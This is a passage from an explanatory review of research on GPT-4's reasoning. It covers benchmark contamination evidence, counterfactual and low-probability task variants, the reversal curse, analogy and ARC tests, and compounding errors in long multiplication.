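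Later models have given mixed results on this kind of test. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o did worse on programming tasks newer than its training cutoff. In Java it solved 52.0% of the older tasks but only 32.8% of the newer ones, and in Scala the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. Its success rate in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, was low throughout and did not fall. If the newer tasks were merely harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, though low scores have less room to fall. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming, found no sudden drop in the scores of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and four other models as it restricted the problems to more recent years.

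The absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used math and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025 to create two kinds of question. In the first, a model had to fill in words removed from a paper's abstract. In the second, it had to solve a new multi-step problem that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from a result in the paper.

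Three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on fill-in questions from math papers published after their training cutoffs than on those from earlier papers. On the multi-step problems, which came from the same kind of source material, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on the later papers. Whether a drop appeared therefore depended on how the researchers wrote the questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is known for a clear drop after the cutoff, but the drop also disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems.

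*Test of Time* argues that models recognize the original wording and that rewriting removes this cue. If so, a drop after the cutoff suggests that a model remembers particular texts, but a model that shows no drop may still have trained on the source material. The comparisons by He and by Roberts and colleagues used problems as published, where recognition should help most.

### Signs of memorized test questions

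Most tests, including MMLU, came out all at once, so researchers can't compare older and newer questions. They can instead check whether the model knows details it could have learned only from the test itself.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, deleted one wrong option from each MMLU question and asked the model to restore it. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer, but it shouldn't reveal which wrong answers the examiner chose. According to the abstract, GPT-4 restored the exact wording 57% of the time and ChatGPT 52%, but in the introduction ChatGPT's figure is 57% and GPT-4's is only one point higher.

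A model can guess some wrong options without having seen the question. In an MMLU question that OpenAI printed as an example, the options are "Lower variance", "Higher variance", "Same variance" and "None of the above". The second is easy to guess from the other three. Deng and colleagues tried to remove questions with closely related options, but some guessable ones may have remained.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same test on newly written questions that no model could have seen. Models still restored some options, but far fewer than on older benchmarks. How much GPT-4 must have remembered to reach 57% therefore depends heavily on how often it could guess correctly. If it could guess 20% of the options without memory, it must have remembered about 46% of them, but if it could guess half, it need only have remembered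 14%.

Deng and colleagues also deliberately trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, and it then restored nearly all the options. The method can therefore detect heavy memorization, and GPT-4's result was well below that level.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested whether gpt-4-0613 could reproduce the text of a dataset. They gave the model the dataset's name and the first part of an item, and asked for the rest exactly as it appeared. One item from WNLI, a dataset about what sentences imply, starts with a dog chasing a cat up a tree. GPT-4 completed it word for word with "The cat waited at the top." When the prompt left out the dataset's name, GPT-4 wrote a different sentence with a similar meaning, which suggests that the name helped it recall the original.

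Golchin and Surdeanu took ten items from each part of seven datasets. They counted a part as contaminated if GPT-4 reproduced at least one item exactly or two almost exactly. By this standard, GPT-4 had seen test or validation items from WNLI and two collections of news text (AG News and XSum). As a check, they also tried the GSM-8K training questions, some of which OpenAI had said it used in training. GPT-4 reproduced at least two of them almost exactly.

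These results show that test data got into GPT-4's training, but not that this raised the scores OpenAI published, which didn't include any of the three datasets. GPT-4 may also have seen the news text in the original articles rather than in the dataset. A sample of ten can easily miss partial contamination. If GPT-4 had memorized a tenth of a dataset, there would be a 35% chance that the sample contained none of the memorized items.

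Different methods can give very different estimates of contamination for the same test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied three methods to samples of MMLU questions with six later models. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of the questions, while a version of Deng and colleagues' guessing test flagged 72.5% on average. Rewording questions to refer to things indirectly lowered accuracy by 7.0 points on average and by 19.8 points in law. The indirect wording may have made the questions harder to understand, so memory may not explain the whole drop. All three methods found the same subjects most affected.

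*MMLU-CF* (2024) instead rewrote the test, collecting new multiple-choice questions and changing them by fixed rules to make leaks less likely. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, scored 88.0% on MMLU but well below that on the new test. This may be because MMLU had leaked, because the new questions were harder, or both.

Recent work has made researchers less confident that they can detect contamination from a model's behavior. One common method looks at the probability a model gives to each word of a question, on the theory that familiar text should get higher probabilities. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) points to evidence that this signal is much weaker for models trained on very large amounts of text. Training on human ratings can weaken it further, according to *Beyond the Black Box*. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) adds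 that small changes in wording can change the result.

Translation can also hide contamination. GPT-4 may have learned some answers to the translated versions of MMLU from English copies of the questions.

### New grade-school problems

The most direct way to find out whether GPT-4 depended on leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM-8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write a set of 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each, and the solver has to find the price he should sell them for to make $24.

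A fair comparison requires the new problems to be as hard as the old ones. The researchers matched the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, and discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer. They then tested the match in two ways:

- People saw four GSM-8K problems and one new one, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
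- People solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM-8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.

GPT-4's score did not drop. It got 91.1% on GSM-8K and 92.3% on GSM1k, a rise of 1.2 points.

| Model | GSM-8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 89.5% | −0.3 |
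| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | −1.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |

The rise for GPT-4 could easily be due to chance (z = −1.16). The 95% interval runs from a rise of about 3.4 points to a drop of about 1 point. With a different prompt, whose examples didn't come from GSM-8K, GPT-4 scored 91.9% and 92.7%. Between April and July 2024, the researchers used the undated name "gpt-4", which by then probably meant gpt-4-0613.

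The large drops for some smaller models show that the method can detect a problem. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM-8K also tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that some had partly memorized the test. But even Phi-2, one of the worst affected, solved half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a contaminated model can still reason, though less well than its benchmark score suggests.

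Zhang and colleagues offered two explanations for why the strongest models' scores didn't drop on new problems. The developers of those models may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favored the second explanation because scores fell for the smaller models from the French company Mistral but not for its largest. It seemed unlikely that Mistral had protected only its largest model from contamination.

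The GSM1k results rule out memory of particular questions as the main reason for GPT-4's score, but they don't rule out practice on similar questions. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of the GSM-8K training set, and the GSM1k problems were designed to be of the same type. Problems with changed rules are a better test of whether such practice explains the score (*Whether a skill survives a change in the task*).

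Scale AI kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other websites, which makes them hard to keep out of later training data. GSM1k was a fair test for GPT-4, but it may not be for models trained after its release.

### How much of the scores contamination can explain

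On grade-school math, remembering the test questions added at most about a point to GPT-4's score, unless GSM1k was noticeably easier. On the bar exam, it probably added very little. OpenAI's search found none of the questions in the training data, and the essay and performance questions were from July 2022, ten months after the training cutoff.

The results on OpenAI's other exams are less certain because nobody outside the company could repeat its search for the questions in the training data. Leaked questions don't seem to have raised the LSAT score. It is unclear how much memory contributed on the AP English exams because OpenAI flagged most of the questions, but GPT-4 got only 2 out of 5 on both, so there is no high score for contamination to explain.

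MMLU is the hardest case. If c is the share of questions that leaked and A is the overall accuracy, the lowest possible accuracy on the other questions is

(A − c) / (1 − c)

This assumes the worst, that GPT-4 got every leaked question right. With its MMLU score of 86.4%, the three estimates of contamination give very different results:

| Estimated share of MMLU that leaked | Lowest possible accuracy on the rest |
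|---|---|
| 0.6% (OpenAI's search) | 86.3% |
| 13.8% (text search in the 2026 study) | 84.2% |
| 72.5% (option guessing in the 2026 study) | 50.5% |

The last two estimates come from tests of other models, so they are only a rough guide to GPT-4. The highest is probably much too high, since models can guess some of the deleted options. Even if it were correct, GPT-4 would have answered about half of the remaining questions correctly, twice what guessing would give. A drop of a few points in GPT-4's score seems more likely, which would leave it well ahead of GPT-3.5's 70.0%.

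Contamination matters most in programming. On HumanEval, removing the flagged tasks lowered GPT-4's score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. But OpenAI searched for the text of the tasks, and GPT-4 may have seen solutions on pages that didn't include it. GPT-4 may also have seen solutions to the Leetcode problems, where OpenAI flagged nothing. Horace He's result suggests that memory could explain most of GPT-4's success on easy, old Codeforces problems. OpenAI used recent contests to calculate GPT-4's Codeforces rating, which helps explain why it was so low.

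## Whether a skill survives a change in the task

GPT-4 did as well on new grade-school math problems as on published ones, but a model that had learned only a routine for that type of problem could have done the same. To find out how far GPT-4's skills extended, researchers changed the tasks by altering a rule, asking for an unlikely answer or reversing a familiar question. GPT-4 usually kept some of its skill, but it often lost half or more.

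### Changing one rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed. They describe a task as a function:

y = f_w(x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, f is the procedure, and w is the set of background rules, such as counting in tens. A test with new questions changes x, while a counterfactual task changes w but keeps f the same.

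In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, so when 7 and 2 make nine, you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again, and the answer is 100.

Wu and colleagues built eleven pairs of tasks like this and gave them to the snapshot gpt-4-0314 and three other models, using zero-shot prompts. For nearly every task, they tried the prompt with and without "Let's think step by step", which usually makes a model write out a chain of thought. They also checked separately whether the model had understood the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, so the right reply to 18 is 20.

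The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with a chain of thought, except for writing Python, where the researchers used only the plain prompt.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2% | 38.6–74.0% |
| Working out what a Python program prints | Lists counted from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Writing Python programs | Lists counted from 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
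| Logic | Premises that violate common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Different word order | 76.0% | 66.0–70.0% |
| Locating objects from compass directions | Directions swapped or rotated | 98.0% | 9.0–71.0% |
| Drawing objects with a program | Upside down or rotated | 86.0% | 47.0–52.0% |
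| Fingering guitar chords | Strings retuned | 42.5% | 10.0–25.8% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A key other than C major | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% |

Python numbers items from 0, so item 4 of the string "qrstu" is "u". Wu and colleagues invented a language that differs only in numbering from 1, which makes item 4 "t". For the program-writing task, the table covers only the 53 problems where this difference would make an ordinary Python solution fail.

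The logic problems gave GPT-4 a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. In the changed version, premises about dogs being the cutest creatures might be about headphones instead. This swap doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 16 points. Wu and colleagues suspected that this result overstated GPT-4's ability, because a model could swap the words back and solve the familiar problem.

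GPT-4 did much worse at chess. It had to judge whether four-move openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In the usual game, for example, the bishop next to the king can move to the square in front of the king once the king's pawn has moved. After the swap, a knight starts next to the king, and it cannot move to that square. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 50.0% with the plain prompt and 53.6% with a chain of thought. The standard error is 2.5 points, so neither score is clearly better than guessing. Yet GPT-4 was right every time when asked where the swapped pieces started.

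Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. It did no better than chance on swapped chess. Misunderstanding the new rules explains little of the drop, because GPT-4 passed 90% of the comprehension checks for base 9 and all of those for the compass directions, where its accuracy fell furthest.

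### What the gap can and cannot show

One explanation for the gap is that GPT-4 had seen the usual versions far more often. The results for addition partly support this. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but which programmers use less. Among the guitar tunings, it did best on "drop D", the most popular alternative.

The changed versions may also be harder in themselves. Wu and colleagues conceded that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. To name a note in an unusual key, a musician may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Some of the gap could come from this extra work rather than from memorization.

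A further experiment suggests that GPT-4 knew more about the unfamiliar bases than its first scores showed. Wu and colleagues put solved additions, with their steps written out, into the prompt:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
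| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

With 16 examples, the gap disappeared in base 8 and shrank from 60 points to about 12 in base 9. Wu and colleagues thought more examples were unlikely to close the remaining gaps because the gains were leveling off. Their reasoning is fair for base 9, but in base 11 accuracy rose by 7 points between 8 and 16 examples, so the limit there is unclear. A prompt doesn't retrain the model, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed to add in these bases, but it did not reliably use that ability when the prompt only stated the rule.

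GPT-4 also tended to do better on a changed task when it did well on the usual one. For example, the types of guitar chord it knew best in the standard tuning were also those it handled best in the altered ones. This would be surprising if it had only memorized the usual answers. Wu and colleagues wrote that reasoning and reciting could coexist, and their results fit that view better than they fit reasoning alone or reciting alone.

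### Probable and improbable answers

Wu and colleagues varied the rules of a task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) also varied how likely the right answer was as a piece of text. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer was likely, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues gave gpt-4-0613 coded versions of real sentences from a news site, grammatical but odd sentences, and jumbles of words. The probable sentences included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and the improbable ones included "Are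 their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly but only 13% of the improbable ones.

Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. But suppose a decoder is slightly unsure of the last word of a sentence about building a bridge. The coded letters fit "owl" 20 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end that sentence. Multiplying the two factors makes "own" 50 times as likely as "owl". GPT-4 made this mistake when the researchers changed "own" to "owl" before encoding the sentence. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that the model's errors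 should follow this pattern, not that it carries out the calculation.

The answer's probability affected GPT-4's accuracy on other tasks too. When GPT-4 had to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was an unlikely one.

McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare ones that are about equally hard:

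| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

The cipher result is the hardest to reconcile with a general skill. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3 but almost none with a shift of 2, even though anyone who can move back one letter or three can move back two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large sample of internet text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. The last row of the table has a similar explanation, because its common formula is the one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

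Ascending and descending order are both common in internet text, and GPT-4 scored 82% on sorting numbers in one order and 80% in the other. Sorting backward was therefore not difficult in itself. Poor spelling doesn't explain the failures with letters either, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the 1,000 words in a separate test.

The prompts in these tests were basic, and most did not ask for a chain of thought. McCoy and colleagues said that other prompts could raise the scores considerably. They argued that some versions of a task are harder for a language model than others, but did not claim that any version was impossible.

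In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with a later model, OpenAI's o1-preview. o1-preview joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

o1-preview scored too high on several of the rare tasks to show a gap between them and the common versions, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", the model again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens to join the second letters of words than the first letters, though it was almost perfect at both. Training for reasoning had greatly reduced the effects of probability but had not removed them.

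### Facts asked in reverse

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it could not name Tom Cruise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found many such cases. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got the right name 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for the child in each pair, GPT-4 succeeded on 33%, even though it had ten tries at each question and needed just one right answer.

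The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 33% covers only pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent, so it could answer in both directions for about 26% of all the parents (0.79 × 0.33). Selecting the pairs this way guaranteed a perfect score in one direction, so some drop in the other was likely. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy. Berglund and colleagues called this part of their evidence tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training data.

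*The Reversal Curse* gets its stronger evidence from other models. It gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1 extra training on invented facts, such as that a person named Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. After learning facts that put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. When it had learned facts with the name first and was given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

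This is a failure to generalize from training, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 could not reason. If the prompt states that A is B, GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A. It has trouble retrieving a fact that it learned in only one direction. People have a milder form of this problem. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forward than backward, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3.

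The training method seems to be part of the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. Those models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

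### The dispute over analogies

The longest argument about changed tasks began before GPT-4's release, with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave analogy problems to GPT-3 (the version called text-davinci-003) and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In some problems, the solver saw a string of letters change, such as "a b c d" to "a b c e", and had to change another string, such as "i j k l", in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. GPT-3 did better than the average student on these problems and on puzzles where the solver fills in a missing number in a grid. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. They ran only preliminary tests on GPT-4, which suggested that it did better still.

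Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar material. In a *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled the alphabet and sometimes used larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then ran a larger test on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and people recruited online.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced letters with symbols. If "b" and "u" swap places, the letter after "t" is "b". So if "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", then "q r s t" should become "q r s b". The prompt listed the whole altered alphabet, so nobody had to remember it.

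Lewis and Mitchell also made two new versions of the number grids. In one, they moved the missing entry, which was always at the bottom right in the original puzzles, to a random position. In the other, they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest kind | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with one added complication | 35.8% | 27.1% |
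| Letter strings with three added complications | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| Number grids, original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Number grids, missing entry moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Number grids, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

The letter-string figures combine the ordinary and altered alphabets. GPT-3 scored 48.8% overall, slightly above GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on the altered ones. On problems with several complications, such as having to carry the change over from letters to numbers (so that "1 2 3 4" becomes "1 2 3 5"), people and models both did badly with every alphabet.

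The number grids give the clearest result. GPT-4 beat people on the original puzzles and still beat them when symbols replaced the digits, so it had not simply memorized patterns of numbers. But it did far worse than people when the gap moved from the last entry to an earlier one, even though it could correctly say where the gap was. One plausible reason is that the model was trained to continue text, and filling in the last entry is much more like that than filling in an earlier one.

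Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to an early version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models are known to count badly, so the researchers tested gpt-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, with and without a tool that let it write and run code.

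The model did significantly worse than people without the tool, but there was no significant difference when it used the tool. It solved 40 of 60 problems when the letters were one step apart and 30 of 60 when they were two steps apart. People also did worse with the larger step. The model performed just as well with a new shuffled alphabet, so it can't have remembered the answers from Hodel and West's published problems.

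The comparison does not isolate the effect of counting, however. Without the tool, the model was told to give only its answer, whereas with the tool it usually wrote out its reasoning and ran code. The reasoning alone might explain part of the gain. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models they tested could usually name the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, which is most of the counting that the one-step problems require.

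Other details favor Webb and colleagues. On one kind of two-step problem, the model got nine out of ten wrong, and the one it got right was the only one where it had used code to measure the step. Almost half of its errors overall followed a simpler rule that fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the whole string. People made errors of this kind about as often.

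The reply is good evidence that a later GPT-4 model could find these analogies when it had help with the counting. It doesn't show that the original GPT-4 could do so unaided, and it doesn't cover the number grids with a moved gap, which Lewis and Mitchell published afterward. Their tests used short prompts without a chain of thought, so they can't show how well GPT-4 would have done if it had reasoned step by step.

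### ConceptARC and later ARC tests

Mitchell also helped create ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles she published with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard in 2023. It belongs to a family of tests called ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, unrelated to the science questions of the same name). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC sorts simple puzzles into 16 categories by the idea they depend on, such as inside and outside, so a solver who has grasped the idea should solve most of the puzzles in that category.

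People solved about 91% of the puzzles. GPT-4 solved no more than about a third in any category.

People saw the puzzles as colored pictures, while GPT-4 received rows of numbers standing for colors, so the test may have partly measured how well it could find shapes in a list. The prompts were also brief. Later in 2023, Mitchell, Moskvichev and Alessandro Palmarini tested GPT-4 again with fuller instructions and a solved example, and it still scored only about 33% overall. They also gave the simplest puzzles as images to a version of GPT-4 that accepted them, and it did worse than the text version. The number format was therefore not the main obstacle, although the image version's weakness at reading images may have lowered its score.

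Reasoning models later improved on these results. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the main ARC competition, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the original ARC test, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so the test was more familiar to it than to GPT-4. In 2025 the foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored below 5%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77.1% on the harder version.

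Mitchell and new colleagues returned to ConceptARC in 2025 and asked reasoning models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. With text input, the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on surface features of the examples, such as the numbers standing for the colors, more often than people's did. A model that produces a correct grid is therefore less likely than it seems to have found the intended idea. The models' accuracy also fell sharply when they received images instead of text.

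### Whether people would do any better

People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task. Few could add in base 9 as quickly and accurately as in base 10, and a chess player would need time to adjust to swapped pieces. If people lose as much accuracy as GPT-4 does, the drop can't show that GPT-4 lacks an ability people have.

Wu and colleagues replied that people might do worse on a changed task when time is limited, but not necessarily when they have time to think and revise. They compared this to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which Arkoudas had also used. But they did not test people, so their reply is a hypothesis. The same distinction could apply to GPT-4, whose accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% once the prompt showed it how to set out the work.

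Lewis and Mitchell's experiments are more informative because people and models solved the same problems. The objection is right about the harder problems. People's accuracy dropped substantially when letter strings had both symbols and an added complication, and most people failed the problems with three complications. But on the simplest letter strings and the number grids, the changes that hurt GPT-4 made little or no difference to people. Different people solved each version of the grids, so their small rise from 71.5% to 77.1% may be due to chance, but GPT-4's 33-point fall is much too large for that.

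A person usually finds a changed task harder because it takes more steps or more memory. GPT-4 could fail a version that took no more work, such as a cipher with a shift of 2, because that version was rare in its training text. Its exam scores are therefore a better guide to its performance on similar exams than on unfamiliar tasks that a person would find just as easy.

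## Problems that need many steps

Long problems are harder because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In 2023 GPT-4 often failed at long multiplication, simple planning and logic games, and it did no better when researchers asked it to check its own work. Some researchers took these failures as evidence of limits on language models in general. Later models have overcome many of these failures, mostly through different training and much longer chains of thought.

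### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent of each other, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

| Steps | 95% right per step | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 0.004% | 37% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve only 37% of problems that need 100 steps. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises that to 90%, so progress can look sudden.

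Real errors rarely fit the formula exactly. They may cluster in certain problems. If a model makes no errors on half the problems and gets 98% of steps right on the others, it still averages 99% per step, but it will solve about 57% of 100-step problems instead of 37%. Each step may also get harder as the problem grows, which lowers the success rate on long problems below what the formula predicts. A model can also correct an earlier mistake and still solve the problem.

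Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, allowed for recovery in a proof about compounding errors. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong at the next step with probability ε, and that a model on the wrong track gets back to the right value with probability c. Its chance of being right after n steps is

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

As n grows, this approaches c / (c + ε). If ε is 1%, the model's accuracy on long problems approaches about 1% when c is 0.01% and 90% when c is 9%.

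Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was much smaller than ε, because they treated recovery from an error as luck. This is reasonable only for a model that doesn't check its work. The proof would apply equally to a person who did long sums without checking them.

### Long multiplication

Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph of its sub-steps, with arrows from each number to the numbers that depend on it. The graph for 7 × 49 has these steps:

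1. 7 × 9 is 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 is 28, and adding the 6 makes 34.
3. Put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

Step 2 needs the 6 from step 1, so it lies deeper in the graph. Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider. The researchers also tested the models on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on a problem about choosing numbers from a list. On all three tasks, the models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the graphs grew.

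*Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system* (2023) quotes results for GPT-4 multiplying two numbers with no solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4 got 59% of the products right when both numbers had three digits, 4% when both had four, and 0% when both had five.

Compounding errors alone can't explain such a steep fall. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If GPT-4 got through nine steps 59% of the time, it got each step right about 94% of the time, and it should have got through 16 steps 39% of the time. The longer problem also needs more additions, but the total number of steps would have to rise sixfold to bring accuracy down to 4%. A likelier reason is that GPT-4 wasn't prompted to show its working. A model that answers directly has to write the first digit of the product before it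 has written out the carries that might change it.

GPT-4 did much better when it wrote out the steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) gave it five worked examples, and it scored 77% on multiplying four-digit numbers and 44% on five-digit numbers, but 3% and 0% on two longer sizes. The choice of examples also mattered. In a statistics blog post, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, Bob (2023) taught GPT-4 the procedure as one might teach a person. It could then multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones.

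### The evidence for pattern matching

Dziri and colleagues argued that the models matched parts of each problem to pieces they had seen in training, rather than carrying out a general procedure. One sign of this was that wrong answers were often partly right. When asked for 689 × 997, GPT-4 answered 687,213. The correct product is 686,933, so the first two digits and the last digit were right.

Some digits are easy to get without doing the whole calculation. To identify them, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain:

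relative information gain = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about a digit of the answer, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after X is known. The gain is the fraction of H(Y) that knowing X removes. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so knowing those digits gives a gain of 1, the maximum. The models learned the shortcuts that this measure predicted.

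The rest of the evidence comes mainly from GPT-3, which the researchers could train further. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training included written steps. Among new problems, it tended to solve those whose sub-calculations had appeared more often in the training data. When it got a four-digit by two-digit product right, its written steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. It seems to have recalled those answers, or parts of them, instead of working them out.

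This is good evidence about how GPT-3 learned multiplication, but it applies less directly to GPT-4 because nobody outside OpenAI could count the sub-calculations in GPT-4's training data. Dziri and colleagues also acknowledged that the link with frequency is only a correlation. Common sub-calculations may be easier. When they examined GPT-4's written steps, they found that it usually got single steps right but carried earlier mistakes forward. That looks more like compounding errors than a model with no grasp of the procedure.

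### Whether the limit was in the model or its training

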